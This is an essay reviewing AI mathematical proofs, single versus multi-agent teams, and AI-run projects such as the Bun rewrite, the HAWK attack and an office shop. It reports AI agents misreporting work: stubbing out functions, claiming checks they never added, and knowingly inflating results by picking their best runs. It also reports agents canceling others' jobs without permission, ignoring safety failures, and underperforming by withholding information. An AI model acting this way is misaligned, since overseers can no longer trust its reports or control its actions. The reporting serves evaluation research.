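This fits what the mathematicians said, but the measure is crude. Zador isn't a mathematician, and he assigned steps to fields automatically, using the names of files and the results in them. A 17-million-line proof can also draw on more fields than a short one simply because it is longer. Five proofs are too few to tell whether the number of fields is due to AI or to the problem, since a person's proof of the Riemann hypothesis might have needed just as many.

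How Alpöge and Claude worked together may be more informative. Alpöge had prepared for the problem since his student days and chose the approach, which started from combining two quite different ideas in a simpler setting. The argument then led to a kind of automorphic form that he had never mastered, and Claude did most of the work there. A mathematician would normally look for a coauthor at that point, so the model took the place of a missing specialist. Like IG's data scientists, Alpöge couldn't fully judge what the model gave him, but he had a program that could fully check it, which they lacked.

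The Unique Games Conjecture is a contrary example. It implies that for many optimization problems, no efficient method can do even slightly better than a standard approximation (unless a whole class of problems widely believed to be hard turns out to be easy). Researchers in this area rely on codes that write down an answer with so much redundancy that a checker can detect errors by reading only a few symbols. OpenAI's proof, also from October 6, depends on a code that specialists hadn't seen. In *Shtetl-Optimized*, Aaronson quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for many years. She wrote that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" and that it used neither of the codes her field knew well.

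That sounds like going deeper in one field, though Moshkovitz was writing on the first night and found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help. The specialists were making progress too. Three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone as the AI proof approached, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). So the model probably won through invention and speed, not because its rivals lacked knowledge of another field.

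Two other results are harder to classify. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. Mathematicians had shown years earlier that this conjecture would imply two others, including one in geometry about the space needed to turn a needle. The proof therefore settles those too, but its consequences for geometry don't show that the proof itself combined fields.

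In December Google DeepMind announced a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about the statistics of certain objects in number theory. AI agents did the work, guided by the number theorist Carlo Pagano. As in Alpöge's case, the approach combined the model's breadth with a specialist's judgment about where to look.

Patel's puzzle is therefore only partly solved. Models can now connect ideas that experts had failed to connect, but in every one of these cases the system was searching for a solution to a problem that people had stated long before. Patel was asking why models don't notice connections, as Swanson did with fish oil, without being told to look for them.

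## One AI agent compared with a team of AI agents, from 2023

Google DeepMind used a team of AI agents for its number theory proof, although several copies of a model contain no more mathematical knowledge than one. Comparing one agent with a team of its copies isolates the harm from coordination better than any study of people can, because the copies differ only in the information they have about the project. If the team does worse than one agent with the same facts, tools and amount of computing, the loss must come from dividing the work.

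### From role-playing to controlled tests

The first popular teams of AI agents, from 2023, imitated human organizations. MetaGPT and ChatDev gave agents the jobs found in a software company, while CAMEL and AutoGen organized the agents' work as conversations (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, *CooperBench*, 2026). Early results encouraged developers to add agents. Teams of five scored 89 percent on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, according to Kim and colleagues.

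But several agents can each attempt a short problem from start to finish and then vote, which corrects mistakes without dividing the work. The teams also usually used more computation than the single agent, which might have improved as much with more computation.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one agent and several kinds of team the same allowance of "thinking tokens", the text a model writes for itself before it answers. The questions required linking several facts. These are average success rates across four models and two sets of questions:

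| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Agents working in sequence | Agents debating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The models barely reasoned with 100 tokens. With more tokens, the single agent did best on average, though debating teams nearly matched it at 10,000.

Tran and Kiela also give a mathematical reason to expect this result:

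1. Let C be everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that a team's final decision maker receives. Other agents wrote M from C.
2. Suppose some rule for answering from M is right 70 percent of the time.
3. The single agent could write the same messages to itself and apply the same rule, so it could also be right 70 percent of the time.
4. If P(C) and P(M) are the lowest achievable chances of error, then P(C) ≤ P(M).

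The argument applies to a model that makes the best possible use of its context, and real models fall short of that. Tran and Kiela tested this by replacing random parts of the context with meaningless tokens. The single agent did better when they replaced 30 percent of the context, but agents working in sequence did clearly better at 70 percent. Adding irrelevant sentences didn't put the team ahead, so a team seems to help mainly when the context is badly corrupted.

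### Which tasks gain from a team

Kim and colleagues compared more kinds of work. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, with computing held equal. Agents in a team either worked independently and had their answers pasted together, reported to a coordinator, debated as equals, or combined a coordinator with some direct discussion (a hybrid). The team figures below are relative to one agent's success rate:

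| Task | One agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Computer administration | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average effect of using a team was close to zero. In financial analysis, one agent could read news and regulations, another could read company filings and a third could look at operations, before a coordinator combined their findings. Crafting a wall in Minecraft takes three steps: look up the recipe, place six blocks and craft. The coordinated teams gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, which everyone could already see, so only the crafting agent was necessary.

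Agents that worked independently did worst on every task except computer administration, where they did best. The poor results are roughly what you would expect from Conway's argument about interfaces, since nobody reconciled the agents' results.

Teams also needed more turns, or steps of reasoning. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, independent agents took 58 percent more, and hybrid teams took 515 percent more. Every arrangement could use a total of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. Spread evenly, that is about 670 tokens per turn for the single agent and 110 for a hybrid team. A long chain of dependent steps is hard to follow with so few tokens per turn.

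Looking for a general rule, Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents tends to reduce success once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. This is plausible, because a strong agent leaves less room for improvement and the agents must still coordinate. But the office tasks are an exception, and the estimate rests on only six benchmarks. When the analysis accounted for similarities between results from the same benchmark, the relationship behind the threshold was no longer statistically reliable.

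The full statistical model explained about 37 percent of the variation in results it hadn't been fitted to (an R² of 0.373). It was better at ranking arrangements, and picked the best one for 87 percent of the combinations held back for testing.

Kim and colleagues estimate that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and coordinated ones 4.4 times. These figures also need caution, as they come from an analysis of the agents' working records. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as one agent. In the statistical model, error amplification had no significant effect on its own, but its interaction with the single agent's success rate was significant.

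### Facts that nobody asks for

Li and colleagues, who devised the puzzle about evacuating a town, built HiddenBench, a collection of 65 hidden profiles for language models. Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents given all the facts.

Groups of GPT-4.1 agents also tried the three puzzles that Li and colleagues had given to people. The groups scored 23.3 percent, while single agents with all the facts scored 73.3 percent. Discussion therefore recovered less than a third of the drop in score caused by dividing the facts, compared with a little over half for people.

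The agents had little trouble using facts once they had them. On 18 of the puzzles, GPT-4.1 groups succeeded 3.7 percent of the time. When the researchers added everything each agent knew to its first message, success rose to 92.6 percent. A simple procedure raised success to 80 percent. Each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason the favorite might be wrong, then summarized the evidence before voting.

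The way Li and colleagues chose puzzles exaggerates the gap somewhat. For 57 of the 65, they kept only puzzles that GPT-4.1 usually solved with all the facts and rarely without them. An engineering team also can't put everything it knows into its first message, so someone still has to judge what matters.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured the same kind of loss in pairs of agents, who knew that each had half of the puzzle. They define

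tax = (one agent's score with the whole puzzle) − (two copies' score with half each)

If one agent scores 0.9 and the pair scores 0.6, the tax is 0.3, or a third of what the agent could do alone. The single agent also got one chance to revise its answer, because a pair can correct itself as it talks. On 32 kinds of puzzle, such as finding a route or assigning items under constraints, failed pairs tended to go wrong at one or more of four stages:

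1. **Grounding:** an agent asserts something that neither half of the puzzle contains.
2. **Querying:** nobody asks the partner for a missing fact.
3. **Integration:** the pair settles on an answer without first putting the facts from both halves together.
4. **Re-derivation:** the partner accepts the answer without working it out again.

Instructions aimed at all four stages recovered about 38 percent of the loss. Engineers reading each other's soil tables and drawings can make the same four mistakes, and the experiment shows that shared expertise doesn't prevent them.

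### Do more capable models make better teammates?

Sun and colleagues found that, across 11 models, the more capable a model was, the less performance it lost by working in a team. The weakest models lost about half of what they could do alone. But Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when given all the facts reliably predicted how well groups of agents running that model would do.

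Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, got a result that looks even worse for more capable models. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information and needed other agents' pieces to finish their own tasks. They lost nothing by sending a piece, could see who held what on a public list, and were told to maximize the group's revenue. Copies of OpenAI's o3 completed 17 percent as many tasks as they would have with perfect play, while copies of the weaker o3-mini completed 50 percent.

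Yadav and colleagues then had a program take over one side of the exchange. When the program answered every request, o3 reached 95 percent, so it could ask for pieces and use them. When the program made the requests and o3 only had to answer, the group stayed at 15 percent. They conclude that some capable models withhold information for no gain. That seems right for o3, but the test may also measure how well a model handles a large number of requests. In the ordinary game, o3-mini answered 95 percent of requests, but only 17 percent when the program made them.

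The three experiments tested different behaviors. Sun's pairs knew that their information was divided and mainly had to combine it, which is close to ordinary reasoning. Li's groups had to suspect that others knew something different. Yadav's agents had to help when only the recipient's revenue would rise. Greater capability probably helps most with reasoning, while suspecting and helping may depend more on how developers trained the model. However, Yadav's experiment included only eight models, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of capability.

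### Programmers who can't see each other's code

Khatua and colleagues tested coordination on more realistic work. In each of 652 tasks, two agents in separate workspaces added different features to the same program and could message each other. Software then merged their changes and tested both features. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent building both features.

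The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages reduced conflicts over who edited which lines but didn't make the finished programs work more often. In one case the agents agreed exactly where each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts closely and attributed 42 percent to an agent that had been told its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code wouldn't exist. Another 32 percent involved broken promises, such as an agent reporting that it had added a check when it hadn't.

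In a smaller test, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 30 percent with four. Each agent normally builds its own feature, so part of the drop may come from the larger team having more to build.

These were models from 2025. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AECP*, used newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, to build whole programs from written descriptions. When the agents coordinated through ordinary messages, they used 26.8 percent of their tokens exploring code that another agent had already explored, and another 22.2 percent repairing mismatches between modules.

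Xue and colleagues replaced the messages with written records that software could act on. Each agent records what its module will provide, and the software compares the finished code with that record. If the record changes, agents that depend on it can't finish until they have read the new version. Apollo's configuration management did something similar on paper. Teams using these records passed 10.6 percent more tests than a single agent and 28.2 percent more than teams using free-form messages, which implies that the free-form teams did worse than one agent. Coordination was still a problem even with better models, but a well-designed interface gave teams a modest advantage over a single agent.

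### What several agents can do better

Several agents can search at once, while one has to search in sequence, so ten agents might need little more than an hour for a question that takes one agent ten hours of reading. Each agent also has its own context window, so the text that one reads and discards doesn't take up space that another needs. Anthropic described a multi-agent research system in 2025 that works this way, with a lead agent that sends others to search and then combines their reports.

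Teams of agents use more computing. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic as reporting that its agents use 15 times as many tokens, but they don't say compared with what. Tran and Kiela cite Anthropic's view that much of the apparent advantage of such teams comes from the extra computing. If so, a single agent with the same computing budget might do as well but would take longer, so someone who needs the answer quickly may still prefer the team. OpenAI also used many agents working together for its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, according to *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026).

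Agents can check one another too. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, designs that used a coordinator or a debate between agents reduced factual errors by an average of 22.7 percent, and by 31.4 percent in financial analysis, where numbers are easy to verify. A coordinator was especially good at catching facts that an agent had overlooked.

### One agent with many context windows

In most of these experiments, the single agent can hold the whole task in its context window. On a project that lasts for weeks it can't, so it has to work from its own summaries and notes. Tran and Kiela's inequality then applies to the single agent as well, because each summary is a message that can't contain more information about the right answer than the fuller context it was written from.

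As an invented example, suppose a summary keeps any given detail 95 percent of the time and an agent summarizes its work 20 times. The chance that the detail survives is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. A team whose members each report once might therefore lose less than a lone agent that has rewritten its own summary many times. The lone agent can avoid these repeated losses by saving a note in a file, but only if it recognizes the detail as important when it writes the note and later checks the file.

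Agents also use long contexts badly even before the context window is full. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes a study in which web-browsing agents succeeded 40 to 50 percent of the time on short tasks, but less than 10 percent when the same tasks came late in a long history. The agents had mostly lost track of the goal and begun repeating themselves, although the information was still in the window. In another study, programming agents in long conversations reread files and retried commands that had already failed.

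Both studies date from 2025, and Albayaydh and colleagues note that the length of task agents can complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling about every seven months. Today's agents can probably work reliably for longer, but a large enough project will still exceed the context window. Such a project requires either one agent that uses many windows in succession or several agents that use them at the same time, and neither has the advantage of an individual with full information.

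### Copies that make the same choice

Copies of a model tend to respond alike when they receive the same information. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows how this can waste effort even when no agent makes an obvious mistake. Nine agents each chose between two services, one able to complete six jobs and the other two. If all nine pick the larger service, they complete six jobs and leave the smaller service unused. The group completes 7.4 jobs on average if each agent independently picks the larger service with a probability of about 75 percent, and all eight if the agents divide themselves sensibly between the two.

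The researchers showed all nine agents in some groups the same number, and showed the agents in other groups different numbers. In two of the models, groups whose agents had different numbers did markedly better, although the agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate. The different numbers gave the copies a reason to act differently.

Giving copies of a model different information can't correct a false belief that they all learned in training. Mixing different models might, but it can also add weaker members to the team. When Kim and colleagues mixed models for web research, teams with a coordinator did 12.6 percentage points worse than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated did 2 points better, largely because of their stronger members.

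### When safety is nobody's task

A team can also behave less safely than the model it is built from. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Catching 95 percent of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients therefore costs at least $1,445 per patient.

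In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager divided it among eight programmers, all copies of the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and at most 5 for the two least capable. But Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task, so tests of a single agent are a poor guide to how a team of the same model will behave.

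Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check the complete program for safety failures. When they noticed one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. Each agent was following its instructions, and users usually want agents to stay within their assigned task.

Mutual review and group chat didn't reliably help. The team did best when the manager wrote down the safety requirements and one programmer was responsible for the whole system and could change anyone's code. That programmer was an integrator, like the systems engineer that the Mars Climate Orbiter project lacked. However, the score depends on the researchers' choice to treat the single agent's balance between money and lives as the right one. Cost was also one of the team's goals, so a lower score means that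 the program gave more weight to money and less to lives.

Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that each work for a different person. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, one agent serving everyone achieved 64 percent of the best possible value, while separate agents that could send messages achieved 30 percent. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent as groups grew from 4 to 16. Some models from other companies canceled or shrank other people's jobs without permission several times per run, while Opus 5 never did.

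Teams often failed for reasons other than missing information. In another setting, agents had to find urgent appointments at a full clinic, and the facts about a patient sometimes arrived over several calls. When they did and an Opus 5 team failed to book the patient in time, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80 percent of cases. Opus 5 teams did better when their agents shared the patient notes and calendar but could not message one another than when they could, 81.0 percent against 69.5 percent. Open-source programmers coordinate through their code in a similar way.

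These agents represented people with different interests, so the losses don't reflect coordination problems alone. Paliskara and colleagues added a leader, an agent with no jobs of its own, and told it to rank everyone's jobs by value. This recovered much of what the groups sharing a computing budget had lost, and groups of four and eight did better than the single agent serving everyone. The explicit instruction to rank by value may account for part of the gain.

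## Projects and businesses run by AI, from 2025

Real projects are usually larger than the tasks that researchers design and score in controlled experiments on agents, and someone needs the result. Several projects from 2025 and 2026 have public accounts of who took part, what the AI cost and what went wrong. Most of these accounts come from companies that sell AI, and few compare the AI with people doing the same job.

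### One engineer and 64 agents

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a language called Zig, which leaves much of the work of releasing memory to the programmer. Mistakes in that work caused many of Bun's crashes. Another language, Rust, rejects a lot of these mistakes before the program can run. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how agents translated all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days that May, under one engineer's supervision. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and supplied an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 for the job.)

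1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with the model how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust. The model turned the discussion into a written guide, and agents added a table showing how long the program needs each piece of stored data.
2. Agents translated three of the 1,448 files as a trial.
3. Up to 64 agents then translated the rest in groups of four. One wrote the code, two looked for errors in it, and the fourth made the corrections.
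4. The agents fixed about 16,000 errors that Rust's compiler reported, and then worked through failing tests until every test passed on all six platforms.

Sixty-four agents can form 2,016 pairs, but at most 96 of those pairs were within a group of four. Agents in different groups coordinated through the guide, the table and the code. This helped Sumner avoid most of the communication that Brooks expected to slow down a large team.

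Some handoffs still failed. Within two minutes of starting on the full set of files, agents sharing a folder began to set aside or erase one another's unfinished changes. They knew what the commands did but didn't know that other agents were using the same files. Later, when Sumner asked for code that compiled, some agents put empty functions in place of those that wouldn't compile. Sumner fixed both problems by changing the agents' instructions.

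The new version also had 19 known regressions, or things that had worked before and no longer did. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the instruction inside an "assert" check, while Rust's "debug_assert" skips it in the released program. One such instruction updated a list that Bun needed, so the feature that relied on it worked in development but failed after release. The reviewing agents were copies of the model that wrote the code, so they may have been prone to the same misreading. They caught other serious errors, perhaps because they saw only the changed code and not the writer's reasons for it.

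Using the model cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner guesses that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year, but says the company would never have given them that year, so the realistic alternative was no rewrite. The 11 days ended when the new code replaced the old in Bun's main repository. Eight weeks later, the new code was still a test version, although Anthropic's own programming agent already ran on it.

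Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, did not admire the project. He writes in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that Sumner used to jump into problems too early, with mediocre results. If that is fair, some of the 128 bugs that the new version fixes may be evidence of poor old code more than of any advantage of Rust or AI.

### GitHub's slower rewrite

GitHub, which hosts software projects, moved the program behind its Copilot agents to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. Using the model cost roughly $120,000. The company advertised this as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) calls that claim true in a narrow sense. Stephen Toub drove the work, but teammates reviewed it and built the parts that let other programs use the new code, and no person read all of the code.

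The agents produced about 8,000 lines a day at GitHub and 70,000 at Bun. GitHub was probably slower partly because it replaced its program piece by piece, so the old and new code had to work together at every stage. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 separate sets of changes, which people reviewed while the company kept releasing new versions. Much of the extra time therefore went into interfaces and checks that Sumner avoided by replacing everything at once.

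Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that nobody could have afforded a rewrite of this size before AI agents. Engineer's Codex (2026) lists similar projects at Shopify, X and Discord in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, and recalls the claim in an essay from 2000 that rewriting from scratch was the worst strategic mistake a software company could make.

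### Why a port is easier than a new design

A port starts with a program that already does what its users want. The old code records thousands of past decisions, so agents can look up context that the staff of a new project would have to create. Bun's tests were also written in a language that let them run on both the old and new versions. They made more than a million separate checks, and any agent could use them to check its own work without asking a colleague.

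The browser project Ladybird used an even stricter check. Its developer, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), required the old and new versions of one component to produce byte-for-byte identical output. The developer directed the work with hundreds of small instructions and finished about 25,000 lines in two weeks, which would have taken several months by hand.

Sumner says the trickiest errors in Bun's port to Rust came from a change to the program's original structure. He wanted to divide the program into about 100 packages so that it would compile faster, but the old code was a single unit with circular dependencies. The agents had to decide where each part belonged before the packages could compile, which was a small design problem in a job that was mostly translation.

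Over ten months of work on .NET, Microsoft's software platform, an AI coding agent's success similarly varied with the kind of task. daily.dev's *Ten months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* reports that engineers accepted 84.7 percent of the agent's attempts to clean up or remove code, but only 54.5 percent of its attempts to make the program faster. The agent did well on mechanical tasks with clear limits and poorly on tasks that required it to judge the architecture.

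Project context made a large difference too. The agent's success rate rose from 41.7 percent to about 71 percent once the team wrote proper setup instructions, although the models probably also improved during those months. More instructions aren't always better. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* reports that one big instruction file failed, and recommends giving an agent "a map, not a 1,000-page instruction manual".

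### Breaking HAWK

Ports test whether a model can reproduce what people have already made. Anthropic's attack on HAWK is a better test of whether a model can do new work in a field where the person in charge isn't a specialist.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message and that nobody altered it. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), an international team designed it to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Its security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice, but nobody knew whether one could be found in HAWK's lattice.

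Several agents running Claude Mythos Preview found such a symmetry while working with one Anthropic researcher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and $100,000. The researcher had studied theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas. The agents read the literature, did the mathematics and wrote the programs.

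Having more than one agent seems to have mattered. One agent rejected the key idea as unworkable, but another found a way to make it work and persuaded the first. A lone agent that made the same mistake might have dropped the idea.

For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key by a factor of about 67 million, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as people had thought. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

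Missing expertise can still be a problem when people have to check a model's work. In a companion result, the same model improved the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. Claude first answered that the task was impossible, and a researcher had to keep telling it not to settle for easier targets. It then found the attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right, because they weren't cryptographers and had to learn the field before they could check it.

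They could check the HAWK attack much faster by running it to see whether it recovered a key. The AES attack would take far too many steps to run, so they had to check it by following the argument. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) also considers the two results very different in quality.

### When research has no quick check

The research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a method of training AI models as good as one that people had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on two models that had never seen the paper describing that method. Each agent had 3,000 hours on a specialized processor and had to do the whole project, from finding an idea to testing it.

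On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But it slowed training, and at equal training time the figure was 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method made no real difference.

Both agents also exaggerated by repeating almost identical experiments and reporting the best results, although their working notes show they knew this would inflate the scores. Suppose a useless method's score varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points, and a reader who sees only that run will think the method works.

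Newer models had apparently memorized the human method from their training text, but they still didn't match its result. Neither did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper. So the agents had trouble carrying out the right idea as well as finding it.

Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 in a test based on two unpublished papers. They gave agents each paper's main question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the papers judged both results and rejected them.

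*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that agents have mostly made progress on tasks where success is easy to verify. That fits the contrast with HAWK and the mathematical proofs of 2026. Epoch's task did have a numerical score, but each experiment was slow and its result partly random, so the score was a much weaker guide than a recovered key. These studies show that broad knowledge and a large budget aren't always enough, but they cover only three research questions in total, too few to show how often agents would fail.

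### A shop in an office

Running a business involves buying, pricing, bookkeeping and dealing with customers, and no test suite can check whether a decision was right. In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop had a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers through the office's messaging system. People from Andon Labs restocked the shop.

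Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but over about a month the shop's value fell from $1,000 to less than $800. Some of its mistakes were basic:

- A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and Claudius didn't take the offer.
- It bought metal cubes that employees had asked for as a joke and sold them for less than it had paid.
- It told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist.
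- It gave employees a 25 percent discount, although nearly all its customers were employees.

Any model can explain why a shop shouldn't sell below cost, so Claudius had the expertise but didn't apply it. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to agree to requests. Knowing more fields doesn't make anyone better at refusing requests, which a shopkeeper must sometimes do because the shop's interests partly conflict with its customers'.

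In the second phase, later in 2025, Claudius ran on newer models and had better tools, including records of what each item had cost. Another agent made custom merchandise, and the shop opened branches in New York and London. The shop had far fewer weeks with losses than before. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as making Claudius look up prices and delivery times before promising anything.

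Anthropic added a chief executive agent to impose discipline, but this helped less. The agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Shared training may explain why it was as generous as Claudius, the agent it supervised. Claudius also offered someone a security job at less than California's minimum wage, and both agents were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them that American law bans such contracts. The law, passed in 1958, was very probably in the models' training text, so they could have known about it without connecting it to the case, as in Swanson's examples.

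The *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in its newsroom in late 2025. Reporters talked it into giving away most of its stock, including a games console, and it lost more than $1,000. Reporters had more reason than ordinary customers to test it, but a real business also has some customers who would try the same thing.

These shops were tiny, the AI models that ran them are now old, and no human ran the same shops for comparison. The shops are still a long way from the automated Google that Patel imagined.

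### A simulated company network

The UK AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks to measure how well models can break into them. Breaking into a real network may require knowledge of many kinds of system, and security firms often divide that knowledge among specialists. On December 1, 2026, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest network without human help in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

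The conditions favored the models. Nobody was defending the network while they worked, their safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than the institute had intended. But nobody had deliberately planted a weakness in the network, and both models did original security research to get in. The result is strong evidence that one model can cover the specialties such a task needs, but weaker evidence of how a model would fare against a company whose staff would notice an intruder and respond.

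An intruder can tell clearly whether an attempt worked, as a programmer can from running a test. If agents need such clear feedback, they may improve sooner at breaking into systems than at work whose quality is a matter of judgment.

### More code, fewer extra releases

According to MIT Sloan, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

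A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose coding takes a share s of the time behind each release, AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. For releases to become 1.3 times as frequent,

s/2.8 + (1 − s) = 1/1.3

This gives s ≈ 0.36. The two figures are consistent if coding was a little over a third of the work. In that case, even instant coding would raise releases by only about 56 percent. The true share could be quite different, because the figures may not describe the same developers and a programmer may make more changes without making more progress.

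Some of the remaining time goes to review. The .NET team found that its bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing it. Nearly two-thirds of the lines its agent added were tests, which people also had to check in case they treated a fault as correct behavior. If review took half of the time not spent on coding, and AI sped up review as much as coding, releases in the example would rise by 78 percent instead of 30.

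Tibo Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's programming agent Codex, said in a podcast interview that AI reviewers already find errors that would take a person hours to locate. According to 龙's *Codex主管Tibo* ("Codex Head Tibo"), Sottiaux expects AI to take over checks for correctness and security, while people concentrate on what a change is for and whether it is worth making. Those questions involve users' needs and colleagues' plans, so faster review won't settle them.

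The gap between releases and downloads has a different cause. Users have limited time and may not want another program, however cheap it was to make. A company can eliminate all its internal coordination work without producing anything more that people want.

### Breadth, copying and price

Sumner's figures suggest that the Bun project finished early mainly because it ran 64 copies of the agent. If all 64 ran for the full 11 days, they worked 704 agent-days, while three engineers work about 690 days between them in a year. By this rough estimate, an agent running day and night did about as much as one engineer does in a working day. Each agent-day cost about $234, much less than a day of an experienced engineer's work.

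This comparison is crude, because 64 was the maximum number of agents, some of them waited for a slow disk, and the year of human work is a guess. A model that knew only programming could probably have done nearly as well, because Bun needed several kinds of programming expertise but hardly any knowledge of chemistry or law.

Breadth mattered more in the HAWK work because it let someone start without finding a lattice specialist, though a model trained only on mathematics and computing might also have found the attack. A broad model was useful in these projects mostly because it already had whichever specialty the user lacked. Few of the projects required combining distant fields, as the bridge footing requires combining knowledge of soils and structures. The shop came closest, and the agents did worst there.

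It is also hard to say how much better or worse the AI did than a human team, because none of the comparisons held effort and time equal:

| Undertaking | Compared with | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bun | Three engineers for a year | Sumner's estimate |
| GitHub's Copilot software | A team for a year or two | Toub's estimate |
| HAWK | Expert reviewers over two years | They missed the attack, but their hours are unknown |
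| New training method | The authors of a published method | Measured results |
| Open-ended research | The authors of two unpublished papers | Those authors' judgment |
| Office shop | Nobody | – |
| Simulated network | Earlier models | Measured results |

The two research tests have the best human comparisons, and the agents did worse than people in both. The most impressive savings are based on engineers' estimates of projects that nobody carried out.

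A project that relies on copies of one model for every specialty also risks losing them all at once, whereas a human project can usually continue when one specialist leaves. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that Fable was unavailable for a time after Bun's rewrite because the US government had imposed export controls.
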